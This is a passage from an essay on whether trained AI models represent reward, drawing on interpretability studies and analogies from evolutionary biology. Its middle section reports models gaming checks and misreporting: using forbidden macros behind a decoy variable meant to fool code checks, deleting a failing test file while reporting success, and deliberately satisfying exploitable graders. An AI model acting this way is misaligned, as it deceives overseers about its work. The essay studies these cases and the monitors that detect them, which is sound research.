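They used AUC to measure how well these neurons predicted success before the model began its answer. AUC is the probability that the probe scores a question the model will get right higher than one it will get wrong, so guessing gives 0.5. Across four models and two sets of questions, the value neurons averaged 0.67. Question length alone averaged 0.62, and for the smallest model it predicted success better than the neurons did on both sets. Some of the signal may therefore reflect how difficult a question looks. Predictions made at the end of the answer were better,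 mostly above 0.8.

Some of the models had learned without a critic. The SimpleRL-Zoo models learned through GRPO, which compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question and does not train the model to predict value. Xu and colleagues also found that the value neurons of one of these models overlapped more than chance would predict with those of a model trained by PPO, which normally uses a critic. Both models came from the same base model, so they may have inherited the signal from it rather than acquired it through reward training.

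When Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter model to zero, the model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Removing the same number of random neurons lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point on average. They also tested other tasks in one layer, where removing the value neurons hurt reasoning much more than the recall of facts.

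The model needs these neurons to reason, but it may not use them as an estimate of success. For example, these neurons may overlap with ones whose activations are unusually large, and removing those could disrupt a model for other reasons. Xu and colleagues mention this possibility and call their causal evidence preliminary. A more specific test would raise the estimate for one line of reasoning, lower it for another, and check whether the model then favors the first.

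The researchers also looked for a signal of prediction error, the quantity a critic supplies to an actor during training. They estimated the chance of success before and after each paragraph of an answer by having the model complete the answer several times from each point. If 2 out of 10 attempts succeed before a paragraph and 7 out of 10 succeed after it, the error is 0.5 without discounting. A probe could predict these errors from a small group of neurons, which the researchers call "dopamine neurons" after the brain cells thought to carry a similar signal. However, they trained and tested the probe only on paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 0.3.

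Engineers can use this signal to improve a model's accuracy. Xu and colleagues had models generate four candidates for each step and kept the one with the highest probe score. Accuracy averaged 72.3% across three models, versus 66.1% with random selection. But a separate program read the signal and made the selection, so the improvement doesn't show that the models use the signal themselves.

A model that predicts its own success does not necessarily represent the reward function either. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the expected reward equals the probability of being correct. Training with different rewards could separate the two. Suppose a model received a reward of 2 for correct answers in geometry and 0.5 in algebra. If the value neurons responded equally to a 70% chance of success in either subject, they would be tracking the probability of being correct. If they responded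 more strongly in geometry, and changing their activity altered the model's choices, they would be better evidence that the model estimates return.

### Unspoken reasoning about graders

A language model can also represent its grader, the process that scores its outputs. Some models write about graders in their visible reasoning, but a model could take its grader into account without mentioning it. The best evidence of this comes from system cards, the reports developers publish about testing their models.

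Anthropic's card for its model Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes two cases in which the company used an activation verbaliser, a tool that turns an activation into a short English description. In one case, a task had ruled out macros, but the model used them anyway and added an unused variable called "No_macro_used", set to "True". At that point, the verbaliser's descriptions included "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics", though the model's own text mentioned no such intent.

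In the other case, the model deleted a test file that its changes had broken, and reported success without mentioning the deletion. About 10% of the verbaliser's descriptions referred to a grader. The prompt had mentioned reward, so it isn't surprising that the model had information about grading. Anthropic calls the phenomenon rare and did not test whether the hidden reasoning affected what the model did, so these two cases show only that the reasoning could be decoded.

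*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) summarises a finding from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor that reads the model's activations detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

In its 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic went further and tested whether the model acted on its awareness of a grader. The tested version differed from the released model in important ways. Researchers applied a verbaliser to the activations at 50 random tokens (words or parts of words) from each coding episode and had a Claude model judge the resulting descriptions. Most of the awareness they found was passive, such as a belief that a grader existed, but sometimes the descriptions suggested that the model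 was deliberately acting to satisfy the grader. This happened almost exclusively in environments where the grader was another model and would be relatively easy to exploit. In these environments, both kinds of awareness increased during training.

Because verbalisers sometimes invent things, Anthropic checked the results with a different method. It compared the model's activations on the phrase "The Assistant is writing code" with its activations on versions that also said the work would be graded. Each difference gives a vector for grader awareness. Episodes that the verbaliser had flagged matched these vectors more closely than other episodes did.

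Steering the model away from grader awareness by suppressing similar vectors made it less likely to flag minor decisions as judgment calls, advertise its own good conduct, and declare that it was following instructions. Its reward for behaviour also fell, most of all when the suppressed vector was the one most specific to exploiting a grader. The content of its solutions changed much less.

This is evidence that the model represented its grader and used that representation, at least when deciding how to present its work. Other factors also influenced its presentation habits. When the researchers rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, those habits became less common and reward fell, but grader awareness decreased only modestly.

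A representation of a grader need not include an estimate of return, and it doesn't show that the model values reward. The model might pursue a high score for its own sake or as a means to something else. Training might also have taught the model habits that it follows when it detects signs of being graded, without giving it any further aim. Experiments that change a model's beliefs about what its grader rewards can help distinguish reward-seeking from such habits.

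### Why a failed probe does not prove absence

Anthropic also searched for grader awareness with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into many simpler features. It found no feature for this awareness in either Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, although the verbalisers did find signs of it. Anthropic suspects that the autoencoders were too small or that its method of interpreting their features was inadequate. If the researchers had used only autoencoders, they might have concluded that the models did not represent their graders.

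A probe can also fail because it is too simple. Suppose a network uses two neurons, each on or off, to record which end of a corridor has the reward. If the neurons match, the reward is on the left, and if they differ, it is on the right. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. No choice of weights and threshold classifies all four combinations correctly, but a later layer of the network could easily do so. A more powerful probe solves this problem but increases the risk that the probe computes the answer itself.

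Researchers may also look in the wrong place or for the wrong thing. The chess probe relied on the discovery that Leela stores a future move on the square where the piece will land. Jenner and colleagues excluded puzzles that Leela failed, because it might have been looking ahead along a different line, which a probe for the correct line would have missed. Similarly, an agent could estimate its return in units that no one tested, or only in situations that the researchers did not include.

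Ablation can also miss representations that a network uses. For example, if a network stores two copies of a return estimate, removing one may not change its behavior because the other still works.

A failed search for a representation of return is evidence that the network lacks one, and this evidence is stronger when the method was more likely to find it. If a researcher starts with a 50% credence that a network represents return, and the probe would detect such a representation 60% of the time and never gives a false alarm, a failure lowers the probability to 0.2 / 0.7, or about 29%. If the probe would detect it 95% of the time, a failure lowers the probability to about 5%. Researchers could estimate the detection rate by trying the probe on networks known to represent return, such as ones that choose actions by comparing Q-values.

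## Animals that achieve fitness without representing it

Biologists have long debated a similar question about animals. Natural selection favours behaviour that leads to descendants, much as training favours behaviour that leads to reward. Many animals behave as if they had calculated how to leave the most descendants, but much simpler mechanisms can produce the same behaviour.

### Fitness, adaptations and cues

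Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, follows the biologist Alan Grafen in treating fitness as a property of a design, measured by the average number of offspring that animals with that design produce. A gazelle killed by lightning before it breeds may still have had a very fit design. The difference between a design's fitness and one animal's number of offspring resembles the difference between a policy's expected return and the reward from a single episode.

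An adaptation is, roughly, a set of characteristics that develops in each generation because, in past environments, it spread its own genes better than the available alternatives did. *The Past Explains the Present* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) gives this definition in more detail. Because the definition refers only to past effects, the human taste for sugar is an adaptation whether or not it helps anyone now.

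Selection can fit behaviour to fitness only through things an animal can detect. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, discusses freshwater plankton that swim up and down each day as the light changes. This probably helps them avoid predators, but their main cue is light. As long as light and danger rise and fall together, the plankton need no information about predators, let alone about their own reproduction.

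Tooby and Cosmides argue in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992) that organisms are "adaptation-executers" rather than fitness-maximisers. Selection builds mechanisms over many generations. Those mechanisms and the animal's present surroundings cause its behaviour, and selection can't adjust what an individual does. Some mechanisms do pursue goals, such as staying warm or protecting an infant, but Tooby and Cosmides are sure that none represents maximum fitness as its goal.

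Symons compares a mind whose only rule is to maximise fitness to a chess program whose only rule is "win". The comparison shows that a final goal is useless without some way to pursue it, but it doesn't show that a mind cannot have such a goal, because a chess program can represent winning and also contain a method for finding moves. Tooby and Cosmides go further and suggest that no computational system could have fitness maximisation as a goal. Their account of animals requires only the weaker claim that selection can produce well-adapted behaviour without such a goal.

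### When to leave a patch

In 1976 the biologist Eric Charnov worked out how long an animal should feed in one place before it moves on. Suppose that t minutes in a patch yield √t units of food, so that food comes more slowly the longer the animal stays, and that the journey to the next patch takes T minutes. The average intake per minute is √t / (t + T). It is highest when

$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{t}} = \frac{\sqrt{t}}{t+T}.$$

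The left-hand side is the current rate of intake in the patch, and the right-hand side is the average rate, including travel time. The animal should therefore leave when the current rate falls to the average, which is Charnov's marginal value theorem. In this example, the solution is t = T.

If the journey between food patches takes 4 minutes, the animal should stay in each patch for 4 minutes. It then collects 2 units of food every 8 minutes, an average of 0.25 units per minute, and its intake has just fallen to that rate when it leaves. An animal with a built-in habit of leaving when intake falls to 0.25 units per minute is therefore optimal, although it measures neither the journey nor the average. A habit of leaving after 4 minutes or after 2 units would work equally well. *Continuous foraging behavior shapes patch-leaving decisions in pigeons* (Hidalgo-Gadea, Güntürkün and colleagues,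 2026) includes a fixed time and a fixed number of items among the simple rules that researchers have described.

The habits fail in different ways when the environment changes:

| Average intake per minute | Journey of 4 minutes | Journey of 16 minutes | Journey of 4 minutes, patches twice as rich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave when intake falls to 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Leave after 4 minutes | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
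| Leave after 2 units | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Best possible | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.50 |

With the longer journey, all three habits make the animal leave after 4 minutes, so it collects 2 units every 20 minutes. It should stay for 16 minutes and collect 4 units every 32 minutes, so leaving early loses it 20% of the possible intake. When the patches are richer, the first habit makes it stay too long and the third makes it leave too soon.

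An animal could do better by using a running average of its intake as its threshold. After the journey lengthens to 16 minutes, the old threshold of 0.25 gives an average of 0.10. If the animal then adopts 0.10 as its threshold, it stays for 25 minutes and averages about 0.122, and one more adjustment brings the average very close to 0.125. *Foraging as an evidence accumulation process* finds in simulations that a decision process with an evolving estimate of available energy makes approximately optimal choices in a wide range of environments. *Foraging Under Uncertainty Follows the Marginal Value Theorem with Bayesian Updating* models real animals as updating a representation of their environment. Such an animal would represent its expected intake, which is close to a return estimate if food is the reward, but it would still not represent fitness.

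The theorem requires no representation. *How optimal foragers should respond to habitat changes* notes that biologists also apply it to viruses that kill bacteria, to predict how long a virus should wait before bursting its host.

### Parasitoid wasps

Parasitoid wasps lay their eggs in or on other insects, called hosts, which the larvae then eat. *The effect of temperature on host patch exploitation by an egg parasitoid* describes a female as arriving at a patch of hosts with a tendency to stay that declines over time until it reaches a threshold and she leaves. Laying an egg can raise this tendency, which makes her stay longer, or lower it.

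The better response depends on how the hosts are distributed. If every patch holds ten hosts, a female laying her ninth egg should leave, because almost no hosts are left. If some patches hold two hosts and others fifty, she should stay, because a ninth egg means she has found a rich patch. A female whose response suits her species' usual surroundings doesn't need to estimate the number of hosts.

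Researchers have found both responses. In *Anaphes listronoti*, the wasp in the temperature study, females left sooner after laying eggs and after rejecting hosts. According to the study, theorists consider this response optimal where patches are similar. Females of *Leptopilina heterotoma*, which parasitises fruit flies, stay longer when they smell hosts, encounter them or successfully lay eggs, according to *The Drosophila‐parasitizing wasp Leptopilina heterotoma*. They also search harder in new patches that contain a material on which they have succeeded before, so their rule includes some learning.

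Researchers infer the tendency to stay from behaviour. *When Parasitoid Males Make Decisions* describes motivation of this kind as a hidden variable, so predicting when wasps leave doesn't prove that they contain a quantity that counts down. The rule also didn't explain every departure. At 15.9°C, the coolest temperature mentioned, the researchers found no behaviour that affected when *Anaphes* females left.

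### Sons and daughters in a fig

Fig wasps provide some of the best-known evidence that animals can match a numerical prediction. One or more females crawl into a fig and lay their eggs in its flowers. Their offspring mate inside the fig, and the young females then fly away. If there was only one mother, her sons compete only with one another to mate with their sisters, so she needs just a few sons. If several mothers share the fig, sons can also mate with the other mothers' daughters, so each mother does better by having more of them. A mother can control the sex ratio because fertilised eggs become daughters and unfertilised eggs become sons.

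Greeff and Kjellberg (2022), in *Pollinating fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems*, review the theory, which began with William Hamilton. When n mothers lay equal numbers of eggs, the best proportion of sons is

$$r = \frac{n-1}{2n}\cdot\frac{1+F}{1+2F},$$

where F measures inbreeding. Inbreeding makes mothers more closely related to their daughters but not to their sons, which favours daughters further. For one mother the formula gives 0, but in practice she needs enough sons to fertilise her daughters and chew an exit from the fig. The observed figures below are typical values from *Interference Competition and High Temperatures Reduce the Virulence of Fig Wasps*.

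| Mothers | Predicted sons, no inbreeding | Predicted sons, F = 0.2 | Typical observed sons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Just enough | Just enough | 10% |
| 2 | 25% | 21% | 25% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 32% | 40% |

Greeff and Kjellberg argue that biologists have exaggerated the fit between predicted and observed sex ratios. When they compared each species with its own prediction, the proportion of sons averaged 1.5 percentage points below the prediction with two mothers and 4.3 points below with three. Averages can also hide large differences between individual mothers.

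A small error, however, barely reduces fitness. In one of their examples, the best number of sons is 45 out of 210 eggs, and any number from 42 to 48 gives at least 99.9% of the maximum fitness. By contrast, in a population where other mothers have equal numbers of sons and daughters, a lone mother with only 10% sons has 80% higher fitness than a lone mother with 50%. Selection for a strong bias towards daughters is therefore much stronger than selection for fine adjustments.

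Much of the sex-ratio adjustment may come from the order in which a mother lays her eggs. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2015), in *Non-quantitative adjustment of offspring sex ratios in pollinating fig wasps*, found that mothers of five species lay most of their sons first. When the researchers killed mothers with ether after an hour of laying, between 66% and 70% of the offspring were male, compared with 14% to 21% when mothers laid for their whole lives.

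Suppose a fig has room for 200 eggs and each mother lays 20 sons before any daughters. A lone mother produces 20 sons and 180 daughters, or 10% sons. Two mothers have room for 100 eggs each, so 20% of their offspring are sons, and four mothers produce 40% sons. No mother has to count the others or assess her sons' chances of mating. With eight mothers, the rule produces too many sons (80%). Researchers have observed a majority of sons in figs with unnaturally many mothers.

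This rule can't be the whole explanation, because mothers in some species lay more sons when other females are present. In one species, researchers cut off the egg-laying tubes of all but one female in a fig, and the intact female still laid more sons than she would have alone. In another, a mother responded to a second female who entered within half an hour but not to one who entered four hours later. These mothers respond to the presence of other females, which normally goes with more competition from outside the family for mates.

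### When the cue misleads

*Ceratosolen galili*, another fig wasp, adjusts its sex ratio in the presence of females of a different species, *C. arabicus*. Greeff and Kjellberg call this adjustment inappropriate because the theory concerns females whose offspring can mate with one another. The wasp responds to the cue even though it no longer indicates the presence of such females.

Reed warblers keep feeding a cuckoo chick that has thrown their eggs out of the nest. In 1983, the biologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported that male Australian jewel beetles were trying to mate with discarded beer bottles, whose shiny brown, dimpled glass resembles a female's wing cases.

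Such mistakes show that an animal isn't responding directly to fitness, but they don't rule out that it represents fitness. A warbler that wanted descendants and believed the chick was its own would also feed it. Similarly, the corridor's reward planner went the wrong way when its reward function was outdated. Cases where the individual knows the relevant facts are more informative.

People who grow up in close contact from infancy tend to feel little sexual interest in each other, which would have reduced inbreeding when most childhood companions were relatives. Unrelated children who grew up together in small groups on Israeli kibbutzim later showed the same lack of interest, even though they knew they weren't siblings. Tooby and Cosmides explain this as the old mechanism operating in new surroundings, and consider it irrelevant whether the avoidance now raises or lowers anyone's fitness.

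Symons gives the example of people in industrial societies, who typically have far fewer children than they could, most of them by choice. Anyone who treated fitness as an overriding goal would choose differently. People can represent fitness, as biologists evidently do, but the example shows that understanding the concept need not make someone pursue it.

### Organisms as if they were maximisers

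Other biologists defend the idea that organisms maximise fitness, but they usually mean inclusive fitness, which also counts an individual's effects on its relatives' reproduction, weighted by how closely they are related. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half. An animal that gives up one offspring so that a full sibling can raise three more therefore increases its inclusive fitness by 3 × ½ − 1 = ½. In *The Strategic Reference Gene*, Fromhage and Jennions (2018) describe the definition and use of inclusive fitness as contentious.

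West and Gardner (2013), in *Adaptation and Inclusive Fitness*, argue that organisms should appear designed to maximise inclusive fitness, because relatedness through common ancestry gives genes across the genome a shared interest, which allows complex adaptations involving many genes to evolve. Grafen similarly describes an organism's characteristics as an instrument that it uses to maximise a quantity.

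These are claims about design. They predict which characteristics selection will favour, as the Bellman equation identifies optimal policies, but don't specify how an animal produces the behaviour. Okasha gives the example of worker honeybees that eat eggs laid by other workers. A biologist may say that the bees eating the eggs want the queen's offspring to survive instead, but this describes the behaviour's evolutionary function. The immediate cause is hormonal, and Okasha considers a bee's nervous system too simple for us to explain the behaviour by what the bee literally wants.

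The two sides therefore disagree less than their language suggests. A biologist can accept both that fig wasps appear designed to maximise inclusive fitness and that they lay sons first without representing fitness. Tooby and Cosmides themselves allow that thinking of organisms as maximisers can be useful, provided nobody takes the metaphor literally. Gardner (2019) emphasises this benefit more. He argues that people solve logical problems more easily when the problems involve agents with goals, so biologists who think in these terms are more likely to notice patterns than those who consider only gene frequencies.

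The disagreement is sharper over psychology than over design. Robin Dunbar, for example, suggested that animals' varied social strategies all express one underlying rule, such as maximising the number of offspring they raise. Symons denies that any such rule could exist in the brain. He also objects that well-adapted behaviour reveals very little about the mechanism behind it.

Okasha argues that attributing a goal to an organism goes beyond attributing functions to its traits, because only a whole organism can have a goal. Treating the organism as an agent therefore assumes what he calls unity of purpose, meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to the same overall goal. This assumption is usually a good approximation, because organisms have evolved ways to suppress conflict among their genes.

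Describing an organism as an agent with a goal is misleading when its traits and behavior don't all serve the same goal. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry a version of the X chromosome that destroys sperm with a Y chromosome. This spreads that version of the X but leaves the fly with far fewer sperm. An ant infected with a liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. This helps the fluke, which needs to get into a sheep, but doesn't benefit the ant.

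An animal can show unity of purpose without literally representing a goal. *Portia* spiders, for example, take detours around obstacles to reach their prey. Okasha explains that they choose each direction according to whether they see horizontal lines, though they appear to plan the route in advance.

The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed two tests for goals in this literal sense. In the first, an experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for food and then makes the food unattractive. If the rat keeps pressing, the action is a habit. In the second, the experimenter changes which action produces the food and checks whether the rat learns the new connection. Okasha thinks the second test is too demanding, but Dickinson argues that rats pass both. The rats pursue food in these experiments, and they could pass without representing the descendants that eating helps them have.

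## Why natural selection builds drives, and how far the comparison with reward reaches

The rats in Dickinson's experiments pursued food, whereas a fig wasp that lays her sons first may not be pursuing anything. Fixed responses can serve fitness so well that it is not obvious why animals would evolve goals at all. Several economists have tried to explain this using utility functions. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and an animal that has one chooses whatever offers the highest expected utility. The function works like a built-in reward function and need not match fitness.

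### Too many choices to specify

One advantage of drives is that an animal needs fewer instructions for choosing. Suppose it encounters foods in pairs and must pick the better one each time. With 5 foods there are 10 possible pairs, and with 100 there are 4,950. Fixing each choice separately takes one instruction per pair, while giving each of 100 foods a value takes only 100 numbers and a way to compare two of them. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, uses this comparison to show that utility becomes the simpler method once there are enough foods. It works because fitness ranks the foods consistently, so a food that beats a second food also beats everything the second food beats.

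A more important advantage appears when circumstances change too fast for selection to keep up. Suppose a day with 0, 1 or 2 units of food adds 0, 3 or 4 thousandths of an offspring on average. Valley A provides 1 unit every day, so it adds 3 thousandths a day. Valley B provides 2 units on half the days in a dry year and on 90% of days in a wet one, and nothing on the other days, so it averages 2 thousandths a day in a dry year and 3.6 in a wet one. If the two kinds of year are equally common, an animal that always goes to A averages 3, and one that always goes to B averages 2.8. An animal that tries both valleys, scores each day as 0, 3 or 4 and settles where its average score is higher gets close to 3.3.

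Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, analyses a general version of this problem as a bandit with unknown payoffs. An animal whose utility function matches the rate at which each outcome produces offspring can adapt to any payoffs with a simple rule of thumb, without beliefs about probabilities. Conversely, he proves that if a rule is optimal for all possible payoffs, the same utility function must be implicit in the choices it produces. The theorem does not require the animal to represent that function.

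Real animals can handle problems of this kind. Robson cites a 1978 experiment in which great tits chose between two food sources with unknown chances of success. The birds gave up some food at first to learn which source was better, and came within 5% of the highest possible payoff.

An animal could in principle judge its options by how many offspring they produce instead of by food, but it has too few offspring to learn much this way. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, give an example in which option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one otherwise, while option B produces two with probability 1/3 and one otherwise. An animal that tries each once, commits to the one that did better and tosses a coin after a tie will choose A only two thirds of the time. It then averages about 1.56 offspring, compared with 1.67 for an animal born with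 a preference for A. After 20 generations at those rates, the animal born with the preference would have about four times as many descendants.

An inborn preference sums up the results of many ancestors' lives, which no individual could observe, and the individual adds information that this history cannot supply. Rayo and Robson (2012) use food as an example in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*. Evolutionary history has established that food is good for an animal, but only the animal can find out where the food is today.

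These models show that a utility function would help, but not that selection produced one. Vromen (2003), in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects that Robson's evolutionary scenarios ignore distinctions drawn by other evolutionary theorists, and that taking those distinctions seriously leads to a somewhat different picture of human behaviour.

### Correcting an animal's mistakes

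Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, show when an intelligent animal would need only one goal, leaving descendants, from which it could work out the rest. In their model, an agent can accept or reject an option, such as a risky chance to eat. It succeeds if it survives to reproduce, which happens with probability p if it accepts and q if it rejects. The agent sees only imperfect signals of p and q, which it uses to form an estimate, δ, of p − q. Success has a utility of 1 and accepting has a utility of y, so the agent accepts whenever y + δ is above 0.

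If y is 0, the agent cares only about success. This is best if p and q really are equal, on average, in the cases where the agent judges them equal. Otherwise, the best y satisfies

$$E[\,p - q \mid \delta = -y\,] = 0.$$

In words, the agent should be indifferent exactly when accepting and rejecting are equally good on average.

In one example, the agent's chance of success with the food, p, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent observes it perfectly. Its chance without the food, q, is always 1/3, but its estimate of q is pure noise, also spread evenly from 0 to 1, so it tends to overrate q. An agent that cares only about success succeeds 50% of the time. The best value of y, the agent's enjoyment of eating, is 1/3, which raises the success rate to about 52.5%. If the agent knew q, it would succeed about 55.6% of the time and would gain nothing from enjoying the food.

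The right utility for an act therefore depends on how badly the animal misjudges it in close cases, not on how important the act is. An animal that likes sex and knows which behaviour leads to it does not need to enjoy courtship as well. People can blink at will, but cannot comfortably go more than a few seconds without blinking. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest this is because people are unlikely to have reliable evidence that it is a good idea not to blink.

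They use the same reasoning to explain temptation. Suppose people can judge well whether a hunting trip is too dangerous, but judge badly whether a famine might be coming. A strong taste for steak would make them eat when they should, but it would also send them on hunts they should avoid. Adding discomfort at leaving a visible steak uneaten would work better, because it affects the decision to eat but not the decision to hunt. This discomfort would be useful even though the sight of an uneaten steak does not itself affect fitness.

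This argument assumes that the agent interprets every signal by the same rule. If selection could equip the agent to reason correctly about each kind of evidence, it would need to value only success. Samuelson and Swinkels consider that much harder than adjusting tastes. Mutations can easily make sexual urges stronger or weaker, but they can hardly build in the knowledge that a random sexual encounter leads to a birth about 2% of the time.

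### Searching for the best reward function

Computer scientists have tested similar ideas by searching for the internal reward function that makes a learning agent fittest. Singh, Lewis and Barto (*Where Do Rewards Come From?*, 2009) placed Q-learning agents in a grid of 36 cells, with food in one corner and water in another. The locations of food and water varied between lifetimes but stayed fixed within each. Eating relieved an agent's hunger for one step, which added 1 to its fitness. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. After a drink, thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 per step.

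The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions that depended only on hunger and thirst, and measured how much fitness agents accumulated over 75,000 steps with each. This was the best one:

| Agent's condition | Fitness gained | Best internal reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

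Thirst does not directly reduce fitness, but every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone included a penalty for it. The most effective penalty lowered a hungry agent's reward by 0.04 when it was also thirsty. If relieving thirst was too rewarding, agents did not eat often enough. With unlimited experience, a Q-learner rewarded only for eating would also learn that it needs water, so the penalty presumably helps because agents learn this sooner.

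In a second experiment, the food was in boxes. An agent had to open a closed box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of about 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise, so agents with this reward learned to open boxes even while the boxes were empty. When food appeared, they began eating at a steady rate almost immediately, whereas agents with a reward based only on fitness first had to learn that opening boxes leads to food.

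Much as in Robson's model, the search found reward functions that captured what was true in every lifetime, for example that water helps. Each agent then learned Q-values that captured the particulars of its own lifetime, such as which corner held the water.

### Why limited agents benefit

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, extended this to engineering, where a designer takes the place of evolution. They argued that an agent whose computing power, memory or learning method is limited often should not have the same goal as its designer.

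In Sorg and colleagues' first experiment, a simulated bird looked for worms at the ends of three corridors. It could see the worm, but planned only a fixed number of steps ahead. If the worm was beyond that range, every action looked equally good and the bird moved at random. Sorg and colleagues gave it a second reward for actions it had not recently taken in its current position, which made it explore systematically. The second reward helped birds with intermediate planning ranges. It made no difference to a bird that did not plan, or to one that planned at least eight steps ahead, which was enough to reach the worm from anywhere.

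In another experiment, the bird had no limit on how far ahead it could plan, but it could see the worm only when both were in the same cell.

| Agent | Worms eaten per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Moves at random | 6 |
| Rewarded only for eating, as the designer would be | 0.009 |
| Best internal reward | 74.5 |
| Remembers where it has looked and plans accordingly | 115.3 |

The best internal reward weighted novelty at 0.989 and eating at only 0.147, although the designer cared only about worms. In a third experiment, the bird could not tell which of two dark cells it was in, and kept entering and leaving the dark area, trying to come out on the other side. When the researchers penalised it for visiting places that its model predicted badly, it walked round those places and ate more than six times as much.

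Sorg and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that an agent without limits would not benefit from an internal reward that differs from the designer's. Even if they are right, such an agent would not need the designer's reward either, since potential shaping can change the reward without changing the optimal policy. Both sets of experiments start with agents built to learn from an internal reward, so they show which rewards suit such agents but not that selection or training must produce them.

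### Comparing fitness with training reward

In discussions of AI motives, evolution has been most influential as an analogy for training. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) called a process such as training or natural selection a base optimiser. If that process produces a system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal, the system is a mesa-optimiser. Human brains were the paper's example. Selection favoured genes that increased inclusive fitness, but it produced people who plan for other ends, and some of them choose not to have children. The paper also explained why selection might favour a substitute goal. A baby who stubs a toe can feel pain at once, but could not possibly calculate how the injury affects the spread of its genes. Samuelson and Swinkels make a similar argument.

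In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) emphasised that human behaviour diverged from fitness as people became more capable. Early humans ate because they were hungry and had sex because they enjoyed it, which served fitness well enough. Their descendants became able to reason about fitness, but they invented contraception rather than adopting fitness as their goal. Soares expects a similar "sharp left turn" in AI, in which a system's abilities suddenly extend to many new situations while its apparent good behaviour does not. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) use the analogy to argue that the results of training are hard to predict. Someone who knew only that selection had favoured energy-rich food would have struggled to foresee ice cream, let alone sweeteners with no calories.

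Critics accept most of these facts about people but dispute which parts of biology correspond to which parts of training. There are two main ways to match them.

| Biology | If evolution corresponds to training | If a lifetime corresponds to training |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient updates | Engineers' search for a good design |
| Genome | Weights | Code for the network, learning algorithm and reward function |
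| Inclusive fitness | Training reward | Whatever engineers judge designs by |
| Innate rewards, such as the taste of sugar | Any goals inside the trained policy | Training reward |
| Learning during a lifetime | Adaptation within an episode, with fixed weights | Gradient updates |
| Connections between brain cells | Activations | Weights |

Hubinger, Soares and Yudkowsky rely on the middle column. Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence), favours the right-hand column. He expects people to keep writing the learning algorithm themselves rather than run an evolution-like search for one.

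### A narrow channel and a dense gradient

The size of the genome supports the critics. The human genome has about 3 billion letters and can carry at most 2 bits per letter, or 6 billion bits in total. A brain has very roughly 100 trillion connections, about 17,000 per bit. The genome therefore cannot specify a person's learned concepts connection by connection. It can specify a body, a learning process and some innate rewards, but a concept such as inclusive fitness has no fixed location in the brain that a gene could specify. Gradient descent does not have this limitation, because it adjusts the same weights that store what the network has learned.

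Selection also provides very little feedback. An animal's whole life contributes only a number of surviving offspring, which doesn't identify which of its habits helped. But a gradient gives a separate direction of change for every weight. Each of the corridor agent's four numbers, for example, received its own adjustments.

The contrast is smaller for reinforcement learning than for other kinds of training. A language model that learns to predict text has an error to correct at every word. If it learns from a reward of 1 or 0 for a whole answer, it may write thousands of words and receive a single bit of feedback. The gradient still covers every weight, but separating the steps that helped from those that did not requires comparing many answers. Even detailed feedback does not determine a policy's goals, because different computations that produce the same actions in training earn the same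 reward.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, makes a related objection to Soares's prediction about abilities. He argues that animals learn a great deal during their lives, but almost all of it was lost when each generation died. Human abilities took off when culture allowed people to pass on what they had learned. Training has no equivalent loss, so he sees no reason to expect the same jump. *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* replies that this account is partly misleading about evolutionary history. Many young songbirds, for instance, learn their songs from adults, so death did not erase all learning before humans. This dispute is mainly about how fast abilities grow, and Pope could be right about that even if trained systems often acquire unintended goals.

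On motives, the critics mainly argue that training reward is more like the brain's reward signals than like fitness. Both kinds of signal arrive while the learner is acting and change the system that will choose its next action. This similarity suggests studying how people's experiences shape what they want, rather than how evolution shaped their drives.

That comparison does not settle the question either, because some people take drugs that act directly on the brain's reward system and others, like the monk in the objection to Cohen's argument, refuse them. Byrnes prefers this analogy but does not find it reassuring, since under either version a learner can want things nobody intended.

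### Knowing the concept beforehand

Ancestral humans had no concept of inclusive fitness, which biologists introduced only in 1964, so selection could not have made them pursue it through explicit reasoning. A language model, by contrast, has usually been trained on text about rewards, graders and reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins. This difference led Turner to revise his view for pretrained models.

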